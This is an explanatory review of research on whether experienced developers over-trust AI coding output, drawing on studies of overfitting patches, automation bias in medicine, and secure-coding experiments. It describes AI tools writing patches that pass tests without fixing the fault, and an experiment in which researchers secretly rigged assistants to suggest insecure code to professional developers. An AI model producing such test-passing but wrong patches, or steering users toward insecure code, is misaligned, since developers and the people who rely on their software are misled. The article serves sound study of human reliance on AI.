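# Whether experienced developers also over-trust plausible but wrong AI answers and patches

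## What over-trust and experience mean here

AI coding assistants answer programming questions, write code and propose bug fixes. Their output can look right, compile and pass tests and still be wrong, so people have to decide whether to use it. Researchers in software engineering, computer security and psychology have studied how well people make that decision, and whether professional developers make it better than students and beginners. The results are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "trust" and "experience" to mean several different things.

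### Plausible and overfitting patches

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, checks that neither coordinate of a new point in the plane is an imaginary number. With automatic evaluation switched off, the check also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The AI tool CodeStory wrote a patch that passed every test applied to it by SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software faults. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined the patch, which skipped the check whenever evaluation was off and so let through points with an imaginary coordinate. The real fault lay in how the check used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, the function's result counted as "true" whatever the input. SymPy's developers had fixed this by testing explicitly whether the imaginary part was zero.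 Even with both patches side by side, Wang and colleagues could not tell that CodeStory's was wrong until they had read the definitions of the functions involved.

Researchers call a fix that passes all the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. An overfitting patch is one that passes without repairing the fault, because the tests do not cover the behaviour it gets wrong. CodeStory's patch was an overfitting patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, stress that plausibility always depends on a particular set of tests. A patch that passes a benchmark's tests may fail a larger set. A correct patch also does not have to match the developers' own. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of the 177 patches judged correct differed in code from the developers' patches.

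Overfitting patches are common enough to matter to anyone who reviews AI output. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of the plausible patches from three AI tools were wrong, though that figure rests partly on a hand inspection of 77 patches, and the tools are now old. Newer agents still produce such patches in security work. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, each with an input that made the program crash. The three best agents stopped that crash in more than 97% of tasks, but solved only 57 to 59% once the researchers added further crashing inputs and checked that the program still behaved properly on harmless ones. The researchers had picked vulnerabilities whose cause lay away from the point of the crash, so the gap is probably wider than in ordinary work.

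### Acceptance, detection and confidence

Over-trust means accepting AI output as correct or secure when it is not, even though the reviewer could have checked it. Few studies measure exactly this. Some measure acceptance, meaning whether reviewers use an AI answer or patch, regardless of what they believe about it. Others measure detection, meaning whether reviewers notice that a particular answer or patch is wrong, or confidence, meaning how sure reviewers say they are of their own judgement.

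Acceptance is the easiest measure of trust to count, but it is also easily misread. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that software engineering articles rarely define trust and often equate it with the likelihood of accepting generated code. They object that time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake also affect what people accept, and that many developers use AI tools whose accuracy they distrust. A reviewer may even submit a patch they sense is poor. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024), participants rated overfitting patches below correct ones, yet most of those given an overfitting patch submitted an overfitting fix.

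Developers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have detected an error. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions about short functions. These assertions are lines of code stating what must be true once a function has run. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and it was no higher when they judged correctly than when they did not.

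Definitions of the closely related term "over-reliance" also differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define it by outcome, as accepting incorrect advice. The review *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025) defines it by process, as accepting AI output without sufficient validation. A developer who accepts a faulty patch after an hour of testing over-relies only by the first definition, while one who accepts a correct patch without checking it over-relies only by the second.

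Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, is one possible cause of over-trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, for instance by merging an overfitting patch. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the tool did not flag, as when an AI reviewer reports nothing and the developer looks no further.

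### Sceptical reviewers and discerning ones

Someone who rejects a lot of AI patches will catch many wrong ones, and will also throw away good work. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell wrong patches from right ones from the general readiness to reject. The measure of that ability is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

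d′ = z(share of wrong patches rejected) − z(share of correct patches rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell correct patches from faulty ones. For example, a reviewer who rejects 90% of faulty patches has a d′ of 0 if they also reject 90% of correct ones.

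Anna and Ben are two invented reviewers. Anna rejects 60% of wrong patches and 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.53. Ben rejects 80% of wrong patches and 30% of correct ones, so his d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. Ben is more sceptical and catches more faults, but he is slightly worse at telling faulty patches from sound ones. If each reviews 100 patches, half of them wrong, Anna lets 20 wrong patches through and rejects 5 correct ones, while Ben lets 10 wrong patches through and rejects 15 correct ones. An employer may well prefer Ben, despite his lower d′, where a missed fault could open a security hole.

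If an experiment shows participants only wrong AI output, we can't tell whether those who rejected more of it were discerning or merely suspicious. Kaufman and Murali showed programmers both correct and incorrect assertions. The programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones and 26.1% of the correct ones. Those pooled shares give a d′ of about 0.6, well below that of either invented reviewer.

*Re-examining the bad news game* reanalyses experiments with a game that trains people to recognise false news. In all but two cases, players became more likely to call headlines false without getting better at telling false from true. Security training could in principle have the same effect on code reviewers, and detecting it would require a test that includes correct code.

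Caution can also lead to errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to people who received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People kept a correct first judgement 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but switched from a wrong one only 34% of the time when the AI was right. The missed corrections mattered a good deal because the AI was right in 77% of cases. None of these tasks involved code, and reviewers of a finished patch often have no first judgement of their own to defend.

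### What counts as experience

Many studies ask participants how many years they have programmed, but this does not separate professionals from students, who may have started at school. Eladawy and colleagues' 40 participants were all students, and they reported a median of six years. Professional experience, meaning paid work as a developer, is a different measure, and about two thirds of Kaufman and Murali's 86 programmers had it. "Professional" is also a broad category. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland for *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* Nearly half had under ten years' experience, and the sample included product managers, interface designers and chief executives as well as developers.

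Security experience means training or work in computer security. A developer may spend twenty years building user interfaces without gaining any, which matters because some of the best-known experiments on AI assistants tested whether the code was secure. Knowledge of the topic is narrower, and means familiarity with the language, library or technique at hand. People who look experienced by every other measure can lack it. Kaufman and Murali asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. Nine had programmed for more than five years, but only one reported a lot of experience in writing assertions.

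Berger and colleagues instead sorted people by how accurately they did the task without AI. This measures skill directly, whereas years of experience and job titles are only proxies for it. But it requires every participant to do comparable work both with and without the tool, and professional developers seldom have time for that. Few studies of reliance on AI use experienced people. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed across many fields, 20 used novices.

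### Three readings of "experience does not protect"

The claim that experience does not protect developers from wrong AI output can mean any of the following:

- (a) experienced people also make the error;
- (b) they make it as often as less experienced people do;
- (c) wrong AI output harms them as much as it harms others.

An invented example shows that (a) and (c) can be true when (b) is false. Suppose that experts write insecure code in 20% of tasks when they work alone and in 50% when an AI tool offers them insecure suggestions, while novices go from 50% to 80%. The experts make the error, so (a) holds. They make it less often than the novices, so (b) fails. The tool adds 30 percentage points in both groups, so (c) holds. One writer could report from these numbers that experience gives no protection against the tool, and another that experts remain much safer, and each would be partly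 right.

It is also possible for (b) to hold while (c) fails. If the experts' error rate rose from 20% to 80% with the tool and the novices' rose from 50% to 80%, the two groups would err equally often with it, as (b) requires. But (c) would fail, because the experts' error rate would have risen by 60 points and the novices' by only 30.

Each reading needs different evidence. To support (a), researchers only need to show experienced people wrong AI output and count how many accept it. To test (b), they need to give experienced and inexperienced people the same tasks with the same output. To test (c), they also need a control group that does the same tasks without the AI tool.

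Only a control group working without AI can show how much of the error rate the tool added, because people also make these mistakes unaided. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a weakness that let a malicious archive write files outside its target folder. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new check compared the folder's path with the file's path letter by letter. It blocked the reported attack but still let files into any neighbouring folder whose name began with the same letters. The project did not close that gap until 2025. If an AI tool had proposed the 2016 fix and a developer had accepted it, the case would have looked like over-trust, even though the project's developers made the same mistake by themselves.

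Studies often express such comparisons as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. When outcomes are common, it is easy to misread an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Kaufman and Murali report that correct assertions were judged accurately 73.9% of the time and incorrect ones 49.0% of the time. The odds ratio is 2.94, but the first rate is only about one and a half times the second.

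In the invented example, the harm from the tool looks equal or unequal depending on the scale:

| Invented example | Insecure without AI | Insecure with AI | Rise | Odds ratio | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4 | 2.5 |
| Novices | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4 | 1.6 |

Statisticians call it an interaction when a treatment affects some groups more strongly than others. These figures show no interaction in percentage points or odds ratios, but they do show one in the ratio of error rates, because the experts' error rate rises by a larger factor. A report that AI harms experienced and inexperienced developers equally therefore needs to state which scale it used. The finding also depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that a study of its size would detect a difference that exists.

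## The view that experience does not protect reviewers

People who hold this view argue that experienced developers review code with habits they formed on human work, and that those habits fail on AI output. Weak programmers tend to leave signs, such as inconsistent names, clumsy structure or comments that don't match the code, and experienced reviewers learn to slow down when they see them. AI tools write tidy, well-commented code whether or not it is correct, so reviewers who have relied on those signs for years may be worse off than beginners who never learned to look for them.

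This part of the argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study felt as confident about wrong assertions as about right ones, which is consistent with the argument but does not show that polish was the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes recommendations look sounder to doctors than they are, but it identified no study that had tested this directly.

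*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study a related question, whether code reviewers behave differently when they think AI wrote the code. The researchers planted faults in human-written code from before October 2021 and, for some participants, labelled certain parts as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Reviewers gave labelled code the same scrutiny and spent more time on it, so they did not accept it merely because they thought a machine had written it. But because the code was identical with and without the label, the experiment could not show whether real AI code misleads reviewers by looking polished.

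Running the code can also give false reassurance. A program that encrypts customers' records with a key written into its own source code will encrypt and decrypt them correctly. Anyone who can read the source can decrypt them too, but an ordinary test run won't reveal that. Overfitting patches, like those Eladawy and colleagues gave to students, cause the same problem in bug fixing because they pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug.

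A ready answer may also keep developers from doing the search that would have found a better one. Developers who start without code open the documentation, compare a few examples and may come across a warning on the way. Once they have working code, they have less reason to look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found something similar among 29 professional developers, who reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to instead of searching the rest of the program, and they judged most of the issues it raised to be valid. This shows that professionals narrow their search when AI gives them a starting point, but not whether they narrow it as much as students would.

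### Thirty professionals and a rigged assistant

People who argue that experience offers no protection often cite Kabir and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and Perry and colleagues' experiment on secure coding, although Perry and colleagues' participants were mainly students. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that fits the question better, because all its participants were working developers.

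The 30 developers in the study came from three companies, which had more than 30,000, about 400 and 60 employees. They had programmed for ten years on average, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten received a tool that generated code from a request in English, ten received a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten received no AI tool. Each group included four security specialists.

Everyone did three short tasks in Python, using Visual Studio Code, a common code editor. They had to encrypt users' social security numbers, look up students in a database by their major, and find the internet address that belongs to a domain name. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks and did not tell the participants. Afterwards they checked the programs for four flaws:

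- a fixed encryption key, written into the program for anyone with the source code to read;
- a weak encryption mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of scrambled text and so reveals patterns;
- SQL injection, where an attacker can slip database commands into a field meant for ordinary text;
- command injection, where an attacker can use such a field to run commands on the computer itself.

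The table gives the share of developers in each group whose program had the flaw. The encryption figures for the group without AI leave out one developer who failed that task.

| Flaw | Code-generating tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

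Of the 90 programs, 89 did what the task asked, so a developer who only ran the code would almost never have found anything wrong. The results for individual participants show 34 flaws in the group with the code-generating tool, 33 of which the tool had suggested. These developers typically typed a short request, skimmed the reply and looked mainly at its logic. Four of them, including two who worked in cybersecurity, were not confident that they understood the code. They pasted it in, checked that the output met the requirement and handed it in.

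The developers without AI did much better on encryption and on command injection, but seldom because they knew more about security. Almost all of them searched the web for how to encrypt data in Python, and four found the same page, whose example happened to use a random key and a sound encryption mode. In the address task, eight wrote safe code by leaving a setting at its default without thinking about it. This supports the argument about displaced search. The code-generating tool replaced a visit to documentation that happened to be good, and the professionals' own expertise did not make up for the loss.

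The SQL flaw does not fit the pattern. Nine of the ten developers without AI introduced it, the same number as in the group with the code-generating tool. Developers had also made the mistake in the plexus-utils fix without help from AI. Most participants used SQL regularly at work and were therefore more confident about it than about the other topics, but this familiarity did not prevent the flaw, with or without AI.

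The completion tool did less damage because many developers searched the web before they started typing. Those who pasted in a complete example never triggered its suggestions, and those who retyped one already knew what they wanted to write. Still, one security specialist who had chosen a secure encryption mode accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, an insecure mode, without question while fixing an unrelated error. He also accepted its fixed key because he did not want to work out how long the key should be.

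The tools were rigged to give bad advice more reliably than an ordinary assistant does, so these rates show how professionals respond to insecure advice but not how often they would receive it. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. CodeGen, the model behind the rigged tools, is also old and small by 2026 standards, but newer tools still give insecure advice. The agents that Shen and colleagues tested in 2026 failed to repair many of the vulnerabilities they worked on.

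### The three developers who resisted

Three of the ten developers with the code-generating tool avoided some of its bad suggestions, though none avoided all four flaws.

The first had no security background. She did the address task without opening the tool and wrote safe code. She said she had noticed in an earlier task that if she started with the tool's answer, she would "end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go". For the encryption task, she took the tool's code and replaced the weak mode with a secure one but left the fixed key in place.

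Another developer, a security specialist with one year of experience by the paper's count, tried to write secure code in every task and repeatedly asked the tool for safer versions. This developer prevented SQL injection by a standard method that keeps commands and data apart. The developer also tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors and, short of time, kept the fixed one. To prevent command injection, the developer blocked two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted that program as secure, although attackers can also chain commands with other characters, so the 70% in the table is, if anything, too low.

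The third, also a security specialist, rejected the tool's code for encryption and for the address task but accepted it for the database. He still wrote a fixed key into his own code. He worried about whether the tool worked, not whether its code was secure, and said he would happily have used the code had he known the tool was reliable. A better tool might therefore have removed the doubt that protected him.

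Oh and colleagues take these cases as a sign that developers review more carefully if they understand vulnerabilities and know that AI tools can suggest insecure code. The one-year specialist fits that description well. The other two seem to have been protected instead by the woman's wish to think for herself first and the man's distrust of an unfamiliar product.

### Security specialists against the rest

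The researchers had expected the security specialists to cope better, and overall they did not. With the completion tool, all six of the other developers chose a secure encryption mode, while only one of the four specialists did. With the code-generating tool the specialists did somewhat better, mainly because two of the three developers who resisted were specialists. Adding up the four flaws across each group's programs gives the following counts:

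| Flaws found, out of possible flaws | No AI tool | Completion tool | Code-generating tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 9 of 16 (56%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Other developers | 7 of 22 (32%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Across both tools, the specialists' programs had 78% of the possible flaws and the other developers' had 69%. This is consistent with the claim that experienced people make the error as often as others. It is less clear whether the tools harmed them as much. Compared with having no tool, the code-generating tool was associated with a flaw rate 19 percentage points higher for specialists and 60 points higher for the others. For the completion tool, the increases were 25 and 14 points. With only four specialists in each group, one person can change these figures substantially. A single specialist accounts for four of the nine flaws in the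 group without AI.

The two kinds of developer were also more alike than their labels suggest. The 18 "non-security" developers mainly built tools for analysing compiled programs, which Oh and colleagues describe as indirectly relevant to security. Most of the specialists had heard of the problems in the tasks, but most did not know secure cryptographic practice. They did worse than the non-security developers even without an AI tool. Either chance put weaker specialists in the group without a tool, or working in cybersecurity was a poor guide to whether someone knew about these four flaws.

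Most of the specialists also said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work because time was short. The one who swapped a secure mode for ECB said he was "so rushed to finish the solution" that he had no time for secure coding. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have paid less attention to security because the tasks had nothing to do with their real jobs. Developers who hand in code they suspect is insecure have accepted it without over-trusting it, but the results table does not separate them from developers who believed their code was secure.

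The researchers also ran an online survey, and its results hint that a security background may raise trust without much improving detection. The 238 participants were mostly students, though 83% said they had been paid to program. Those who reported security experience were more willing to trust AI-generated code than those who did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that this group felt able to find and fix any problems. But in the survey's quiz, only 20 participants found the vulnerabilities in both of two short code samples, although 194 reported some security experience. Reported experience correlated only weakly with quiz scores (0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and quiz scores had no statistically significant relationship with trust.

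The survey also shows how much stated trust can differ from acceptance. Only 12% of those who had used code-generating tools said they often trusted the code. The professionals in the laboratory, who were different people, accepted most of such a tool's suggestions.

### Years of programming

Oh and colleagues also split the 30 developers into those with less than four years' experience and those with four or more. The less experienced developers appeared to write slightly more secure code, but the researchers found no statistically significant correlation in any task between years of programming and how often the insecure suggestions succeeded.

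Some of the percentages in this part of the paper are wrong. It lists four of the 13 less experienced developers as using a secure encryption key, but gives this as 69.23%, which is the share who used an insecure key. It gives the same percentage for the four who chose a weak encryption mode, when 69.23% is the share who did not. The counts match the results for individual participants. By those counts, 31% of the less experienced developers used a secure key and 31% chose a weak mode, compared with 19% and 50% of the more experienced developers.

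The paper also contains smaller errors. For command injection, it reports seven out of 16 as 41.18%, which is the percentage for seven out of 17, and it reports 13 failures where the results table shows 14. The text and the table also differ on which developer in the group without AI avoided SQL injection. These errors don't reverse the finding, because the two groups remain close on both command injection and SQL injection.

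The split is harder to reconcile with the reported average. If 13 developers had under four years' experience and all 30 averaged ten, the other 17 must have averaged roughly 15. The paper gives the experience of six of those 17, which ranges from 4 to 15 years, so the remaining 11 would need an average of about 18. Yet at least 22 of the 30 participants were 35 or younger. Perhaps the researchers measured years of employment for the split and years of programming for the average, but the paper does not explain the difference. This discrepancy makes the comparison weak evidence about long experience in particular, as does grouping developers with four years' experience and those with fifteen together as "more experienced".

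### Automation bias in other skilled work

Evidence that experience does not protect experts in other fields would strengthen the case for expecting the same of developers. Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. The standard review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), covers two related failings. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the automated one competes with the others for their attention. Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. The review found both failings in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

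This review concludes only that experts are vulnerable too, though people sometimes cite it for the stronger claim that they are as vulnerable as novices. Several experiments with radiologists have tested whether experience reduces the harm.

In the best-known of these experiments, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans. The radiologists graded each scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks, after seeing a grade they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten were all correct, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

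| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion, but on any scale, wrong advice harmed them less than it harmed the less experienced groups. A wrong suggestion multiplied the odds of an incorrect reading by about 16 for inexperienced radiologists and by between five and six for very experienced ones. Moderate experience gave little protection. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience.

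The size of these falls should be interpreted with some caution. The radiologists had a suggestion for every scan, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the results measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they respond to a tool in real use.

Another reading experiment found that experience gave stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, once without AI and once with AI marks, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable when reading without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced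 readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, and a false alarm gives the expert a specific spot to check.

A tool that wrongly finds nothing may be more dangerous, because it doesn't direct the reviewer's attention anywhere. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cases less. This is direct evidence that people search less when a tool appears to have searched already, although the report does not compare radiologists by experience. For code, the nearest equivalent is an AI reviewer that approves a faulty patch without comment.

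Training in AI use did not fully protect doctors from over-trusting wrong AI answers either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

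Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. It is probably larger for those three cases alone, since the other three came with sound advice. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the flawed advice without eliminating it. The published summary does not separate junior from senior doctors.

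### Whether fluent explanations mislead experts

The largest medical comparison is relevant to both experience and the fluency argument. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw either a plain-language explanation from a large language model or one of two kinds of visual explanation.

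Among lay people, the written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. The prediction alone raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. A fluent justification therefore made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, which is consistent with the argument about tidy code. The physicians, by contrast, benefited from AI help overall and gained most from the prediction alone, and wrong advice did not lower their accuracy.

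This result is weaker evidence for the benefit of experience than it appears, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. They had to name the disease from scratch, a much harder task than the lay people's choice between two options, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly. The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the experienced doctors did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

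The medical evidence therefore suggests that experts make the error too, but that wrong advice harms them less than it harms beginners. Anyone who argues that developers are different needs to explain what protects experienced doctors and why developers would lack it.

The dermatology study offers a possible answer. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. To test whether the order matters, the study had some participants give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first deferred to it more and did worse when it was wrong. This held for both physicians and lay people, and Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred especially strongly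 when a written explanation came first.

A developer using a coding assistant usually describes a problem, gets a solution, and only then starts to judge it, which is the order in which the physicians did worse. Checking is often harder too. A reviewer may have to read several unfamiliar functions to see why a patch is wrong, as Wang and colleagues did with the SymPy patch, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The developer in Oh and colleagues' experiment who left the tool closed during the address task avoided the risk of starting from an AI solution, and her code for that task was secure.

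## The view that experience does protect reviewers

Xu suggested that doctors resist wrong advice because they already have a diagnosis in mind, and people who think experience protects developers make a similar argument. Someone who has built a dozen login pages knows roughly what the code should contain before asking an AI tool to write it, and can compare the tool's answer with that expectation, which a beginner doesn't have.

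Storing passwords is a good example. A safe program adds a random string, called a salt, to the password and puts the result through a calculation that is very hard to reverse, called a hash. It stores the output instead of the password, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. A program that stores plain passwords registers users and logs them in just as well, so a test run won't reveal the fault. But a developer who has stored passwords before will look for the hashing step and notice that it is missing. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who already knew about password storage, tested the code for security at each step, and caught this fault in the first answers from Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

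Experienced developers have also seen many common faults. Someone who has fixed an SQL injection vulnerability learns to concentrate on the few lines that join a user's text to a database command. Similarly, a developer who had worked for years on the functions behind the SymPy fault might have spotted the bad patch without looking up their definitions.

Experience may also teach people when to stop and look something up. In Oh and colleagues' study, developers without AI avoided encryption flaws largely because they found a good web page. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 54 Android developers in which those who used official documentation or books wrote safer code than those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of almost 900 of the site's users, designed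 in partnership with OpenAI. When they wanted to learn something, 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers turned to AI first, while experienced developers split almost evenly between documentation (30%) and AI (29%). The difference is modest, and the question was about learning, not reviewing a patch.

Developers also tend to use AI for familiar work. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. An experiment that gives professionals an unfamiliar task may therefore understate how well they handle their usual work.

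Some evidence from earlier experiments fits this view. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less than inexperienced ones, and in Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants with security experience were less likely to copy the AI's output. Oh and colleagues' results fit it less well, because familiarity with SQL did not prevent the SQL flaw. But their developers were short of time, whereas Jost and colleagues gave developers more time and told them to pay attention to security.

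### Building a login page with and without Gemini

Jost and colleagues recruited participants through the freelance marketplace Upwork. After they excluded 30 people who had not followed the rules on AI use, 159 participants remained, split equally into three groups of 53 that used no AI, the free version of Gemini or the paid version. All had Upwork profiles, but only 91 gave freelance development as their main occupation. Another 37 worked as developers in industry and 18 were students. Participants averaged 6.5 years of development experience, and half had five years or less.

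The participants had to write part of a small web application in Python, in which users could register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. They worked on their own computers, could consult any other resource, and had two days to submit the program for a payment of $60. Half of them took two hours or less. The researchers did not tell them that the study compared AI tools, because a pilot participant had withdrawn after learning they would have to work without one.

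Each program could earn five points, one for each of these protections:

- storing passwords safely, with a salt and a suitable hash;
- preventing SQL injection;
- preventing cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers;
- preventing cross-site request forgery, where another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended;
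- checking that input is valid, for instance that a submitted link is a proper web address.

Two researchers inspected every program by hand and cross-checked their findings with two automatic scanners. They scored security only for the 138 programs that worked.

| Result | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
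| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Mean security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

On average, a program had about three of the five flaws. The Gemini groups scored a little higher than the group without AI, mainly because they stored passwords more safely, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The largest difference, between paid Gemini and no AI, was close to significant. If Gemini had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have arisen by chance about 6.5% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

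Two features of the study may have hidden some of Gemini's effect. Twelve people in the free group failed to produce a working program, compared with three in the paid group and six in the group without AI. If bad advice from Gemini caused any of those failures, the security scores don't reflect it. The researchers also relied on participants to report which tools they had used, so some people in the group without AI may have secretly used it.

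### More experience, slightly safer code

Participants with more programming experience tended to write safer code. The correlation between years of experience and security score was 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. One participant had 40 years' experience, far more than almost anyone else, and one such outlier can noticeably shift a correlation this weak.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each person's group, security experience, workload and confidence in their security skills. The paper gives two different results for programming experience. In the text, each extra standard deviation of experience (about five years) multiplies the odds of passing a security check by 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.81). In the table of results, the odds ratio is 1.23 (1.05 to 1.45). Both results are statistically significant.

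The smaller odds ratio, 1.23, fits the rest of the data better. The text equates 1.43 with a rise from 30% to 38% in the chance of passing a check, but the mean scores imply that participants passed about 41% of the checks. Starting from 41%, an odds ratio of 1.23 raises the chance to about 46%, which adds 0.25 points to the five-point score, while 1.43 would add 0.44. The correlation of 0.2 implies a gain of about 0.2 points, much closer to the gain from 1.23. Five more years of experience was therefore associated with roughly one extra protection in every four programs.

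Earlier research on experience and secure coding is mixed. Jost and colleagues cite a study of 307 GitHub users in which more experienced people wrote safer code, and another on password storage in which years of Java experience made no significant difference.

### Security experience pointed the other way

Participants who reported security experience scored slightly lower than those who did not, with an average of 1.95 against 2.20. The paper again gives two odds ratios, 0.75 in the text and 0.77 in the table, and neither is statistically significant. The gap appeared almost entirely among people who used the paid version of Gemini:

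| Mean security score (number of programs) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) |

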